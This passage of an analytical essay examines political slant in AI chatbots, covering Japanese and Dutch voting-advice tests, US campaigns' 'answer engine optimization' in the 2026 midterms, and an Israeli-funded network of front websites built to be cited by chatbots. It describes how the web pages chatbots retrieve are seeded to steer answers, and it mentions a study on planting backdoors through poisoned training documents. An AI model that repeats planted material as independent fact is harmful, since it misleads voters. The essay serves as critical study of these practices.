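Akahata is a poor test of whether a model can tell independent journalism from party content, because it is a newspaper that belongs to a party and the models had only two labels to choose from. Miyazaki and Hall concede that calling it news media isn't plainly wrong, but summaries of their work have dropped this qualification. *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), describes the models as unable to distinguish independent journalism from partisan content.

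A model could mislabel Akahata as journalism without this affecting its advice. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same Akahata articles twice, once as they appear online and once with a clear note that a party publishes them. If the note didn't change the model's recommendations, the mislabelling would probably matter little.

### The slant without web search

When Miyazaki and Hall reran the test without web search on 11 March, the lean towards the Communists became much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed about the same or grew slightly in GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast.

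They then tested four newer and more capable models. Left-leaning opinions raised GPT-5.4's recommendations of the Communists by 56 points with search and 60 without. The increases were 43 and 42 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and 46 and 40 for Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same lean with search but refused to answer 96 of 100 prompts without it.

These later runs were small. Each model got 100 profiles per setting, only four of which had no opinion, so every comparison uses a baseline of four answers. The runs also took place more than five weeks after the vote, when a search could turn up the result. However, removing live search made little difference in three of the newer models, which suggests that it wasn't the main cause.

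The results therefore considerably weaken the proposed mechanism as an explanation of what happens during a search. In two of the older models, slanted sources probably added to a slant from training. In the rest, the slant from training seems to be enough to explain the lean. Miyazaki and Hall nearly say this when they call the lean a "structural feature" of the models, although their abstract attributes it to the information environment.

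Akahata's open website could still be the original cause if its pages were in the training data. A model that learned about Japanese politics partly from the site's free archive might favour the Communists even when it cannot look anything up. This is plausible, but Miyazaki and Hall did not examine any training data. The explanation is also harder to apply to GPT-4o Mini, because its training data end in October 2023 and any blocking of crawlers by news sites that began later cannot have contributed to its trained slant.

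Two opposition parties merged to form the Centrist Reform Coalition, a rival of the Communists, only weeks before the election, so most of the models could have no information about it without searching. Turning off search removed the Communists' pages, but it also removed information about this rival, which might have pushed recommendations towards the Communists. Reiwa and the Social Democrats are older, so this would not explain why the models passed over them.

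### The Dutch test

On 21 October 2025, eight days before the Dutch general election, the country's data protection authority warned voters not to ask chatbots for voting advice. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the authority had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat with 1,500 fictitious voters, asking for three party choices each time.

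The authority based its voters on established Dutch voting aids, according to Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote*. These websites, the best known of which are StemWijzer and Kieskompas, ask people about a series of policies and show which parties agree with them most. This gave the authority a baseline for comparing the chatbots' answers.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of two parties first in over 56% of cases. These were the PVV, the far-right party of Geert Wilders, and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. One chatbot did so in over 80% of cases. Four parties, including the Christian Democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a voter's views matched theirs exactly.

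That last detail is stronger evidence than the 56%. If most of the invented voters had been firmly left-wing or right-wing, the chatbots might have been right to recommend two parties most of the time. But a chatbot should recommend the CDA to a voter whose answers match the party's exactly, however many other voters lean left or right.

The slant was against the centre and the smaller parties, so it would be easy to miss on a scale from left to right. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the PVV's share as 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA's as 25%, so a test that only averaged the answers would have shown the chatbots to be close to balanced. For the same reason, a company could not fix this slant by moving its model a little to the left or right.

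The authority blamed unverifiable training data and information from the internet that may be wrong or out of date. An open party newspaper probably doesn't explain the Dutch result, since the two favoured parties are opponents. The simplest explanation for both countries may be that when a model has to name one party for a left-wing voter, it names the one its training texts most often connect with left-wing views. That could well be GroenLinks-PvdA in the Netherlands and the Communists in Japan, who are small but have opposed changes to the constitution in print for generations. Neither test was designed to check this. If this is right, a small party with an excellent website may still get few recommendations.

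Some Dutch voters, especially younger ones, are interested in AI election advice. In a survey in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for this, compared with 8% of those aged 35 to 54 and 6% of older people.

### Who exposed the slants, and what followed

Two academics, Hall and Miyazaki, exposed the Japanese slant, and a regulator exposed the Dutch one. None of them stood to win votes. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, but the study did not include Meta's models, and he and Miyazaki have published their data and code, so anyone who suspects a bias can rerun the test. Both cases count against the claim that people discover a model's biases only when they can profit from them, but neither shows political actors discovering those biases.

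Reiwa, the Social Democrats and the CDA had an obvious reason to look for these slants. Neither Miyazaki and Hall's paper nor Hall's essay mentions a Japanese party that noticed or responded to the problem. Finding it would have done little good in so short a campaign. The academics' results came out on 17 March, more than five weeks after the vote.

It is also unknown whether anyone in the Communist Party knew of the advantage. If the party never commented on it, that would be equally consistent with ignorance and with quiet use. Akahata existed long before chatbots, and free articles also attract human readers, so the party need not have put them online for AI models. On present evidence, the party resembles the governments that benefit from a slant without having done anything to exploit it.

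Hall predicts that parties will start writing their policy pages for AI models, as American campaigns have begun to do. To limit the advantage some parties gain, he wants election commissions to publish all the parties' positions in a standard form that models can read, and newspapers to give AI companies licensed access. He does not report that any Japanese newspaper has reopened its site to AI companies because of the study, and the lawsuits against Perplexity suggest that publishers have other priorities.

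The March runs show that the slant persisted in newer models. They can't show whether exposing the slant led to a correction, because Miyazaki and Hall completed them by the day the paper came out.

The Dutch findings at least reached the government. The authority repeated its concern in its February report on AI, which lists chatbots as a risk to the information voters receive during elections (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). The interior ministry told parliament in a letter on 4 March that it had spoken with OpenAI and Anthropic about their responsibilities during elections (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude was not among the four chatbots tested.

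Bikker, a member of parliament for the small Christian party ChristenUnie, asked what the government had done with the authority's findings. Websites offering AI voting advice for the March 2026 local elections had prompted the question by giving voters false information and even recommending parties that did not exist. One of the sites, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its maker took it offline.

The interior minister, Heerma, replied that the findings had helped prompt the talks with AI companies. Bikker and Heerma's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026) also shows that no Dutch body had the power to act against an AI voting aid that gave unreliable advice. The state had always kept out of voting aids to stay neutral, and Heerma was still considering whether it should have a role. European law treats AI systems meant to influence how people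 vote as high-risk, but the Dutch law needed to enforce this was not ready.

A memo to the minister, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), says that the authority would present a second study of AI voting aids on 12 March. Heerma's answers, dated the following day, do not report that any chatbot had become fairer to the neglected parties. To show a correction, the second study would have had to test the same chatbots, or at least their successors, with the same voters.

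The authority had instead asked AI companies to stop people from using chatbots for voting advice. A chatbot that always refused would mislead nobody about the CDA, but the Japanese results suggest that refusals can be inconsistent. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.6 refused every voter who gave no opinion but made a recommendation as soon as the voter gave one, which is when the slant appeared. GPT-5 Mini refused 38% of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers, and it generally refused right-leaning voters somewhat more often than left-leaning ones. Inconsistent refusals like these would leave the slant in the answers to more detailed questions.

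Heerma also advised parties that find mistakes in a voting aid to contact its provider themselves. This may be the quickest way to get an error fixed, but a private complaint leaves no public record. If the provider changes its answers, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it corrected a slant or gave in to the party that complained.

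## Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms

American campaigns found that they could change chatbots' answers by changing the web pages that chatbots read, without contacting the AI companies. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters chose the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and thousands of state and local officials. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), which presents research from Princeton University, cites survey estimates that 8% to 40% of adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question. Even the lower figure was enough to create a market for influencing chatbots' answers.

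### How a campaign changes an answer

A campaign that practises answer engine optimization (AEO) first lists questions voters are likely to ask, such as which primary candidate would do most for small businesses. It asks several chatbots each question more than once and records which candidates appear in the answers and which pages the chatbots cite.

Two tools built by Democrats automate this step. According to the political news site NOTUS, the chief analytics officers of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign built Caucus AI, which stores answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about candidates in each state, along with the sources. Run for Something, a progressive group that recruits young candidates for state and local office, launched CampSight in June. It queries the chatbots in ordinary browser sessions, so it gets the same product a voter would, and it can pose as different kinds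 of voter, such as a single mother who cares about child care. By its launch it had tracked more than 300,000 of these conversations, according to Run for Something (2026). CampSight shows candidates where a chatbot's description of them differs from their own.

The campaign then rewrites its pages to present policies as questions with direct answers, often in bullet points, a format that campaigns think chatbots prefer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Policy positions that used to be brief blurbs are now much more detailed, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns*. Operatives also advise publishing on several platforms because they believe Gemini draws heavily on YouTube and Grok on X.

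Next, the campaign adds missing information to sites it doesn't own, mainly Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American politics. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes an experiment by Caucus AI in which new text on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to reach a chatbot's answer. The experiment didn't test whether Wikipedia's volunteer editors would let a flattering edit stand, and operatives told NOTUS that campaigns find the site hard to edit.

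Finally, the campaign asks its questions again. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for the Missouri legislature, used CampSight and added a page of questions and answers about himself to his website. A chatbot that had recommended his primary opponent, Tanya Lakins, for her focus on small businesses then recommended Lloyd. One pair of answers is weak evidence, because a chatbot can name different people on successive tries and other pages about the race may have changed. Zhang and Xiao's experiment with Japanese election pages makes the effect more believable, since rewrites for a named candidate often helped there too.

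American Bridge, a Democratic group that researches Republican candidates' records, uses AEO against them. In 2025 it began publishing this research in a form that chatbots could easily search. In January 2026 it put a large collection of it online with an AI search tool for campaigns and podcasters, according to Politico's *How a Democratic heavyweight is using AI in the midterms* (2026).

People who do this work disagree about which sources matter, and advice that works in June may well be useless by October. Run for Something's researchers found that chatbots cited Facebook far less often than Reddit or LinkedIn. But according to Higher Ground Institute's *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), practitioners who monitored California's June primary reported that Facebook was among the most cited sites. Caucus AI found that three chatbots all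 repeated "Fish. Family. Freedom.", the slogan of Alaska Senate candidate Mary Peltola, but it doesn't know why.

### When a race is missing from the answers

In small races, much of this work was telling chatbots that the race existed. A candidate for the board of the Denver area's transit district found that chatbots gave uncertain answers about what the board did, and CampSight's makers say that chatbots often answered that such offices didn't exist. Ballotpedia didn't list the Denver race. Jordan Haines, Run for Something's chief technology officer, recounts in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* that the candidate arranged profiles there for himself and his opponents to get the race listed.

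The candidate wanted to get noticed, but his opponents also got noticed, and voters could find out who was running. His effort had this wider benefit because all the candidates were worse off when chatbots didn't recognise the office. Once a chatbot has information about the race, the candidates' interests diverge, since it can recommend only one of them for a single seat. Candidates acting in their own interest are therefore most likely to improve chatbots' answers about the races on which chatbots have the least information.

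Other gaps in chatbots' answers hurt only one side. For a while, chatbots that Run for Something tested in Mississippi omitted the Democrat when asked who was running for the US Senate. Amanda Litman, the group's co-founder, told NOTUS that this was due to a lack of well-structured information, not censorship. Whatever its cause, such an omission helps the other candidates, and a Democrat who fills the gap makes the answer more accurate. Filling this gap would count as a correction if someone had published tests from before and after.

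Publishing little can also put a candidate at a disadvantage even when she appears in a chatbot's answer. The West Virginia voter who discussed his ballot with ChatGPT asked about immigration in the Senate race. ChatGPT listed several positions of the Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito, but gave less information about her Democratic opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, because she had published less on the subject, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). ChatGPT avoided guessing her views from her party, which seems right but gives an advantage to candidates who publish more.

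Some candidates missed easy opportunities. During California's primary, chatbots constantly cited the state's official page of candidate statements, but only one of the four candidates for governor the practitioners tracked had submitted a statement.

### Ossoff, Collins and the Republican economic story

Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, commissioned a larger study from Evertune, a company that sells AEO to brands. David Plouffe, who managed Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, advised the project. In July, Evertune ran 63,000 prompts through six AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries. The prompts covered national issues, the two parties' positions and the Georgia Senate race between Democratic senator Jon Ossoff and Republican congressman Mike Collins.

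The chatbots cited Ossoff's pages more often because the pages were detailed and clearly labelled, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. More citations don't necessarily mean more favourable answers.

Republicans did better on the economy. The chatbots gave a fairly coherent account of the Republican position, which was to produce more energy and cut the cost of government, but only fragments of the Democratic arguments. Evertune attributes this to how consistently each party presents its case across campaign pages, official records and news coverage. Republicans also held the White House and both houses of Congress, which may have made it easier to maintain a single message.

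If the Democrats' message really is scattered, a chatbot that presents it that way is accurate. But the chatbot could still favour one party if it does more to organise that party's message. A test could give a chatbot two equally disorganised sets of policy papers, swap the party names, and check whether it writes a better argument for one party than for the other.

Both companies gain from the conclusion that campaigns should improve their online material. Orchestra had no strong reason to hide the Republican advantage, because Democrats worried about their message are potential clients.

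Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* reports about 650,000 prompts a week about Republicans or Democrats in August, but only about 40,000 concerned the midterms. Caucus AI estimated in July that at least 16 million voters were getting election information from AI, including search summaries. If each asked one question a month, that would be about 4 million questions a week, a hundred times Evertune's midterm figure. Evertune may have counted only the users in its own panel, or defined midterm prompts narrowly.

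Evertune also found that about 86% of ChatGPT's sources for midterm questions were outside publications, mostly news sites, compared with 41% of sources across all the prompts it ran in July. Campaigns' own pages can thus make up a much smaller share of the sources than Zhang and Xiao found in Japan, so an American candidate may gain more from a local newspaper interview than from another page of bullet points on the campaign's website.

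None of the six products named a candidate when Evertune asked whom to vote for, but some chatbots did in longer conversations. Yale researchers had about 2,500 regular chatbot users in 35 states talk to chatbots about their Senate races in October. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports that when users asked for a recommendation without sharing their views, only Grok recommended candidates with any regularity, in 14% of such conversations. Once users had shared their views, ChatGPT named a candidate in 79% of cases and Claude in 40%. The Japanese tests showed a similar pattern. A campaign that tests only one-line questions could wrongly conclude that chatbots never recommend candidates.

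### Offers to buy a recommendation

In October, Reuters saw a presentation that the Texas firm Visigent had prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Reuters' *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* reports that Visigent proposed hundreds of policy pages and citations designed for chatbots, and paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite. The firm also proposed posting on Reddit, which it believed chatbots weight too heavily, and changing the material repeatedly until the chatbots' answers matched Minogue's platform.

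Visigent's chief executive, Thomas Howell, said its political fees start at $5,000 a month and can reach $50,000 with paid placements. The presentation also listed success fees of up to $200,000 for winning a "category" of question. A firm paid this way earns more if chatbots recommend its client, whether or not the recommendation suits the voter who asked. The presentation shows what the firm offered but not what the Minogue campaign bought, and the campaign did not answer Reuters' questions.

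Visigent's offer comes closer to harnessing than anything Lloyd or the Colorado candidate did. Visigent had identified a tendency it believed chatbots share, and planned to use it for one candidate through pages that voters might think were independent. Publishing a candidate's policies clearly on his own site only gives chatbots facts they lacked. American Bridge's work falls between the two. The group has discussed it openly with reporters, and its research may be accurate, but if chatbots find detailed criticism of Republicans and little comparable material on Democrats, their answers will acquire a source slant.

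However, a preference for Reddit or bullet points is not itself political, and either party could use it. None of these campaigns or firms is known to have found that a model leaned left or right on an issue and then steered voters towards that question. The midterms therefore support a narrower version of the objection, in which political actors look for quirks in how chatbots choose sources rather than for value slants. Political and commercial motives also overlap, since a firm can now make money by finding out what sways a chatbot's answer and selling that knowledge to a campaign. Governments can buy similar services, as Israel has.

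The way chatbots leave out some news sites may favour one political side. Run for Something's researchers found that chatbots often omitted sites with paywalls and publishers that were suing AI companies. Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, found in February that AI tools could read far-right sites and sites with very low factual standards more easily than centre-left or highly factual ones. The situation in Japan is similar, with newspapers closed and a party paper open. But AI tools don't necessarily cite the sites they can read, and Evertune's results suggest that ChatGPT mostly chose established news sites for election questions.

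AI companies may already have made it harder to influence chatbots through Reddit. Haines told Reuters that in summer 2025 his team saw Reddit comments appear in chatbot answers the next day. He said the manipulation he feared had not happened in 2026, because the models had become better at recognising reputable sources. But CampSight was still recommending Reddit posts to candidates in July, and Visigent was still selling them in October. A published test that planted the same harmless claim on Reddit in both years could have shown whether the models had changed.

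### How much went on in private

About six months before the election, NOTUS interviewed more than a dozen strategists from both parties and found that most had hardly thought about influencing chatbots. Pat Dennis, the president of American Bridge, said many groups weren't trying because there was no established method yet. A few who were trying suspected that others were doing the same in secret.

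Litman said in the summer that she knew of nobody on the right with a tool like CampSight. NOTUS looked for one and found none, and the two Republican committees it asked did not reply. The Visigent presentation shows that a Republican candidate could at least get an offer of such help by October. The public learned of this only because someone showed Reuters the document. Visigent's clients include six political campaigns, which it would not name.

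Most of what is known about AEO in the midterms comes from organisations that benefit from publicity. CampSight charges campaigns from $9 to $250 a month, with custom prices for large races, and had more than 300 candidates and organisations on its waiting list in October. Evertune also sells its services, and American Bridge wants people to use its research. Campaigns have less reason to discuss their work publicly. According to Litman, large presidential campaigns often use tools like CampSight internally and never offer them to the public.

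*AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (Schneier on Security, 2025) says that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed the use of data while relying heavily on digital advertising and voters' social media data. The essay warns that the most effective uses of AI in 2026 might also come to light only later. This isn't evidence that any particular campaign was secretly exploiting a model's slant.

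### Why conservatives use left-leaning models

Republican campaigns use AI more than Democratic campaigns do, even though most tests find that the leading models lean left. This suggests that campaigns don't value AI mainly for its slant. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 64% of Republican consultants used AI every day in their work, compared with 49% of Democrats, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*. Higher Ground Institute, which promotes AI among Democratic campaigns, puts the Republican lead at roughly 20 points.

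Most of the uses Axios describes don't depend much on a model's opinions. Republicans use AI to scan social media for trends, make cheap advertisements and identify new donors. If a model drafts a fundraising email with a phrase they dislike, they can delete the phrase. A slant matters much more when a voter asks a chatbot about a candidate, because the campaign can't edit the reply before the voter reads it.

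Campaigns that poll simulated voters would have a reason to look for political slant in AI models. Some Republican strategists use Aaru, a company whose AI agents play the voters of a particular area and answer polls. If the underlying model made conservative voters sound too liberal, a campaign would get misleading results when it tested its messages. A campaign that found such a slant could correct its own results without telling anyone. Republicans who have used Aaru told Axios that it represents an area's voters well.

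Far-right parties in Europe show a similar pattern. *Why have far-right parties emerged as disproportionate adopters of generative AI?* (Sizoo, Che and colleagues) describes how Germany's AfD, France's National Rally and Italy's Lega have used AI-generated images and other content since the 2024 European elections. Cheap content is especially useful to parties with little money and few friendly journalists. Users can sometimes get around a model's restrictions by presenting a request as fiction. None of this requires a model that shares the party's views. The paper also notes that researchers have rarely studied how parties might exploit a model's political bias.

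There is little sign that campaigns choose models for their slant. The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini, and an official told Axios this was because Gemini works well with the committee's existing tools. Some developers do appear to see demand for slant, since Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a new class of more conservative chatbots. Among voters, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* found in March that 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. If the models' left lean put Republicans off, more Republicans than Democrats should have been uncomfortable, although many people may not know about the lean.

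Heavy use by conservatives therefore counts against the idea that political actors choose AI for its values. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would exploit a slant in other people's chatbots. In AEO, Democrats may even be ahead, since the most visible projects were Democratic and some Republicans doubted that their own side was leading.

### After the vote

The Princeton researchers tested ChatGPT through the accounts of real users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine in the four days up to the election and again about a week after it. Two other AI models rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told whether it drew on ChatGPT's memory of the user.

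ChatGPT's memory of past conversations moved its answers slightly towards the user's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This complicates AEO, because a campaign that tests from a fresh account will see slightly different answers from those its voters see. The overall lean was larger than this effect. Answers to a set of news questions repeated in both rounds averaged about −0.9, on the Democratic side. Some of these questions asked what had happened at a Trump rally, so an accurate report of false claims could have been rated Democratic.

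In the first round, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 replies to voters who gave a priority and asked whom to choose. In the second, when users asked whom they should have voted for, it named a better match in 34 of 616 replies, usually a Democrat, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). This isn't clear evidence of a slant, because one of the priorities was the cost of childcare, on which a Democrat may have had more to offer. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the change came from the election being over or from the past tense of the question.

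The sources changed much more. Before the election, 78% of the voting-advice answers cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. The share of all answers citing Ballotpedia fell from 38% to 10%. A campaign may spend months getting its pages cited, but OpenAI can change which sources ChatGPT relies on just before people vote.

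Neither round tested whether AEO had changed any answers or votes. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* concludes that AI disinformation did not disrupt the election, but this does not show whether AEO had an effect, because AEO can work with true statements.

Run for Something could have done a proper experiment by choosing at random which candidates on CampSight's waiting list got the tool first. It could then have compared the answers chatbots gave voters about those candidates with their answers about the candidates still waiting. Any consistent difference would have shown how much AEO adds to a campaign's ordinary publicity.

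## Israel's contract to influence chatbot answers

Israel paid a firm to build a set of websites that look like separate organisations, whereas American campaigns mostly tried to change chatbots' answers by publishing more about themselves. The firm's filings are public under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 US law. It generally requires a firm that does political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, file its contract, and put a notice on the material it distributes.

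Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025. Its contract was with Havas, an international advertising group working for Israel's foreign ministry. Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank, reported that the contract was worth $6 million. Among other things, Clock Tower X would deploy "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

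The wording is clumsy, but Parscale has since confirmed to reporters that he was using the websites to influence chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. So this is a clear case of seeding, unlike the Japanese Communist Party's free newspaper.

### How $6 million became $46.5 million

The first contract paid $1.5 million a month for four months. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) lists the clause about chatbots as one of many things Clock Tower X promised in return. Each month the firm would make at least 100 videos, graphics and other items, plus 5,000 variants of them, and buy 50 million views. Most of the content was for young people on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. The firm would also work pro-Israel messages into the programmes of Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is an executive.

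A second filing followed on 26 December. Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* describes it as raising the contract's value from $6 million to $9 million. In June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a schedule of seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October, a total of $31.5 million. Each payment is labelled "Digital Advertising".

*Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, published by Drop Site News in July 2026, gives the total as $46.5 million. This is the sum of $6 million, $9 million and $31.5 million, so it counts the December contract's $9 million as additional to the original $6 million. If the $9 million had included the original $6 million, the total would be $40.5 million. The higher figure seems more likely, because Clock Tower X reported in May that it had received over $15 million. But some of the $46.5 million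 was not yet due when Drop Site published the article.

The contract covered more than influencing chatbots, so Drop Site's description of all of it as an attempt to do so is misleading. Responsible Statecraft's *Trump pal funneled millions of Israeli gov't cash into US media* used the May filing to trace $13 million that Clock Tower X had passed on to other firms. SparkFire, which sends people AI-written text messages and replies to their answers, received $6 million. A political consultancy received nearly $5 million for advertising, polling and similar work, and Salem's advertising arm received more than $500,000. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump's former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* reports that Time magazine found the campaign also relied on conservative influencers, who were paid according to how far their posts spread.

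The filings don't give a separate price for the websites, but another Israeli contract offers a rough comparison. An advertising firm called Piro agreed to a $900,000 pilot project that covered audience research, writing, distribution and measurement, according to NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026). If Clock Tower X's websites cost a similar amount, they account for a few per cent of the $46.5 million, and an advocacy group with a modest budget could afford similar ones.

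### Eleven websites with few readers

By March 2026 the network had at least 11 websites, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. Each has its own purpose. Allyvia argues that the alliance with Israel benefits Americans, Paxpoint presents Israel as a country seeking peace, Justorium covers law, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checking site. Together they have published hundreds of articles, including one claiming that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations. *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026) found that after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, the network carried articles describing Iranians as celebrating the strikes.

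Most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month, according to Drop Site, and the main video on Allyvia's home page had 364 views when Poulson looked at it. Such low traffic matters little if a chatbot repeats the sites' content to its users, though it would be dismal for an ordinary publicity campaign.

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes how the team designed the pages. Market Brew, a search company in which Parscale's firm invests, built a simulated AI platform and tested which pages it would pick up. Pages did best when they cited solid sources, kept a factual tone and were tightly structured. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, and that the aim was to make the team's facts "eligible" for an answer.

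So the team looked for a tendency that chatbots share and wrote its pages to fit it. As with the American campaigns, this tendency doesn't favour any political side. Critics of Israel could also write well-organised pages, and many human rights groups already do.

Parscale did think that chatbots had a political slant that hurt his client, though. According to Axios, he believed they drew mostly on anti-Israel information. *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source for OpenAI and Google-Powered AI News*, in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, makes a similar complaint. Its analysis found that Al Jazeera, Qatar's state-funded broadcaster, was one of the two top sources that ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity used on the conflict. This is some evidence about which sources they use, but it doesn't establish that their answers are slanted, since a chatbot can cite Al Jazeera for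 a casualty figure and Israel's army for its response.

Israel's response fits the earlier analysis of incentives, whether or not the slant was real. Israel can publish its own pages without anyone having to prove that the slant exists, and as the client it controls the result.

### Conflicting tests

In March, the Washington Examiner tried and failed to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite the network. In April, Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using language from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its material, but the team declined to share any data.

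Drop Site had more success in July, when it asked Perplexity whether enhancing military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes", and its top source was Allyvia. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the network. According to NoonPost, a news site strongly hostile to Israel, Gemini also brought up the network's sites when asked about the benefits of technological cooperation.

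These results conflict less than they seem to. The Examiner and Axios didn't report testing Perplexity or Copilot, which produced Drop Site's main examples. Gemini is the only chatbot in both sets of results, with no citation in March and at least one in July. By then the network had had four more months to publish and get noticed, and the questions were different. Chatbots may also cite different pages when asked the same question again, so a few failed attempts can't rule out occasional citations.

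Drop Site's questions also suited the sites. Allyvia exists to argue that the alliance benefits Americans, so a question about those benefits closely matches its content. A question about the alliance's drawbacks for the United States might have produced different sources and a different answer.

Tests of Piro's work also gave conflicting results. Piro runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that looks like a think tank. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that the institute published more than 100 articles in under a month. Some have titles based on questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as whether Israel's army is the most moral in the world. According to Calcalist, Politico found in August that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the institute on Gaza and antisemitism. But Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT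 Results About Gaza and the IDF* describes similar tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity in which none cited it.

Together, the tests show that some popular chatbots sometimes cite pages that Israel paid for, but none of the tests shows how often this happens when people ask their own questions.

### From a citation to a changed answer

A citation shows that the search tool found a page and the chatbot listed it, but not that the page changed the answer. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" to Drop Site's question without Allyvia, since many American officials and think tanks hold the same view. Citations can also be wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that several of these tools invented links or cited copies of articles instead of the originals.

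NoonPost suggests a better test, which is to ask the same question many times with the source available and many times with it blocked. If Perplexity answered "Yes" in 70 of 100 attempts with Allyvia available and in 68 of 100 with it blocked, the site would make almost no difference, however often it appeared in the list of sources. If the second figure were 40, the site would have changed many answers. The test should block the whole network at once, because another of its sites could take Allyvia's place.

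Chatbots may also cite a page because few others cover its topic. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that chatbots may cite Kremlin-linked sites for this reason, on topics that reliable outlets have neglected. Gaza is widely covered, but few independent outlets publish a page on how cooperation with Israel's technology firms benefits Americans, so the network may do best on narrow questions like this.

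Drop Site also looked for signs that the articles had entered the models' training data, which would create a trained slant. According to NoonPost's account of the analysis, Drop Site found 912 captures of the network's pages between January and June 2026 in Common Crawl, a free web archive that AI developers often use for training. Paxpoint had 220, Allyvia 158 and Fact Signal 108.

This is weak evidence, because Common Crawl holds billions of pages, developers discard much of it, and a capture doesn't show that any company trained on the page. Drop Site therefore also asked chatbots questions that did not appear to trigger a web search. It found stronger signs of the network's information in Gemini and Copilot than in Perplexity, and none in ChatGPT or Claude. But a chatbot can search the web without showing it, and Israeli officials make many of the same arguments elsewhere. The evidence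 would be more convincing if a model repeated an unusual phrase or mistake that appeared only on the network's pages.

Drop Site supports its concern with an October 2025 Anthropic study, in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, in models of every size tested. That number is a poor guide to how many articles it would take to change a model's answers about Israel, because a rare trigger appears in little other training data, while a vast amount of other writing covers the war in Gaza.

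The disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis concluded that the operation was working, which is fair if "working" means getting cited, but there is no evidence yet that it has changed opinions. In a recent Pew survey cited by Axios, 60% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier, and the Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front* judges that Israel's new tactics have not made up for the unpopularity of its policies. Support might have fallen further without the campaign, but any effect through chatbots would probably be too small to see in national polls. In the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot barely moved opinion.

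### The notice at the bottom of the page

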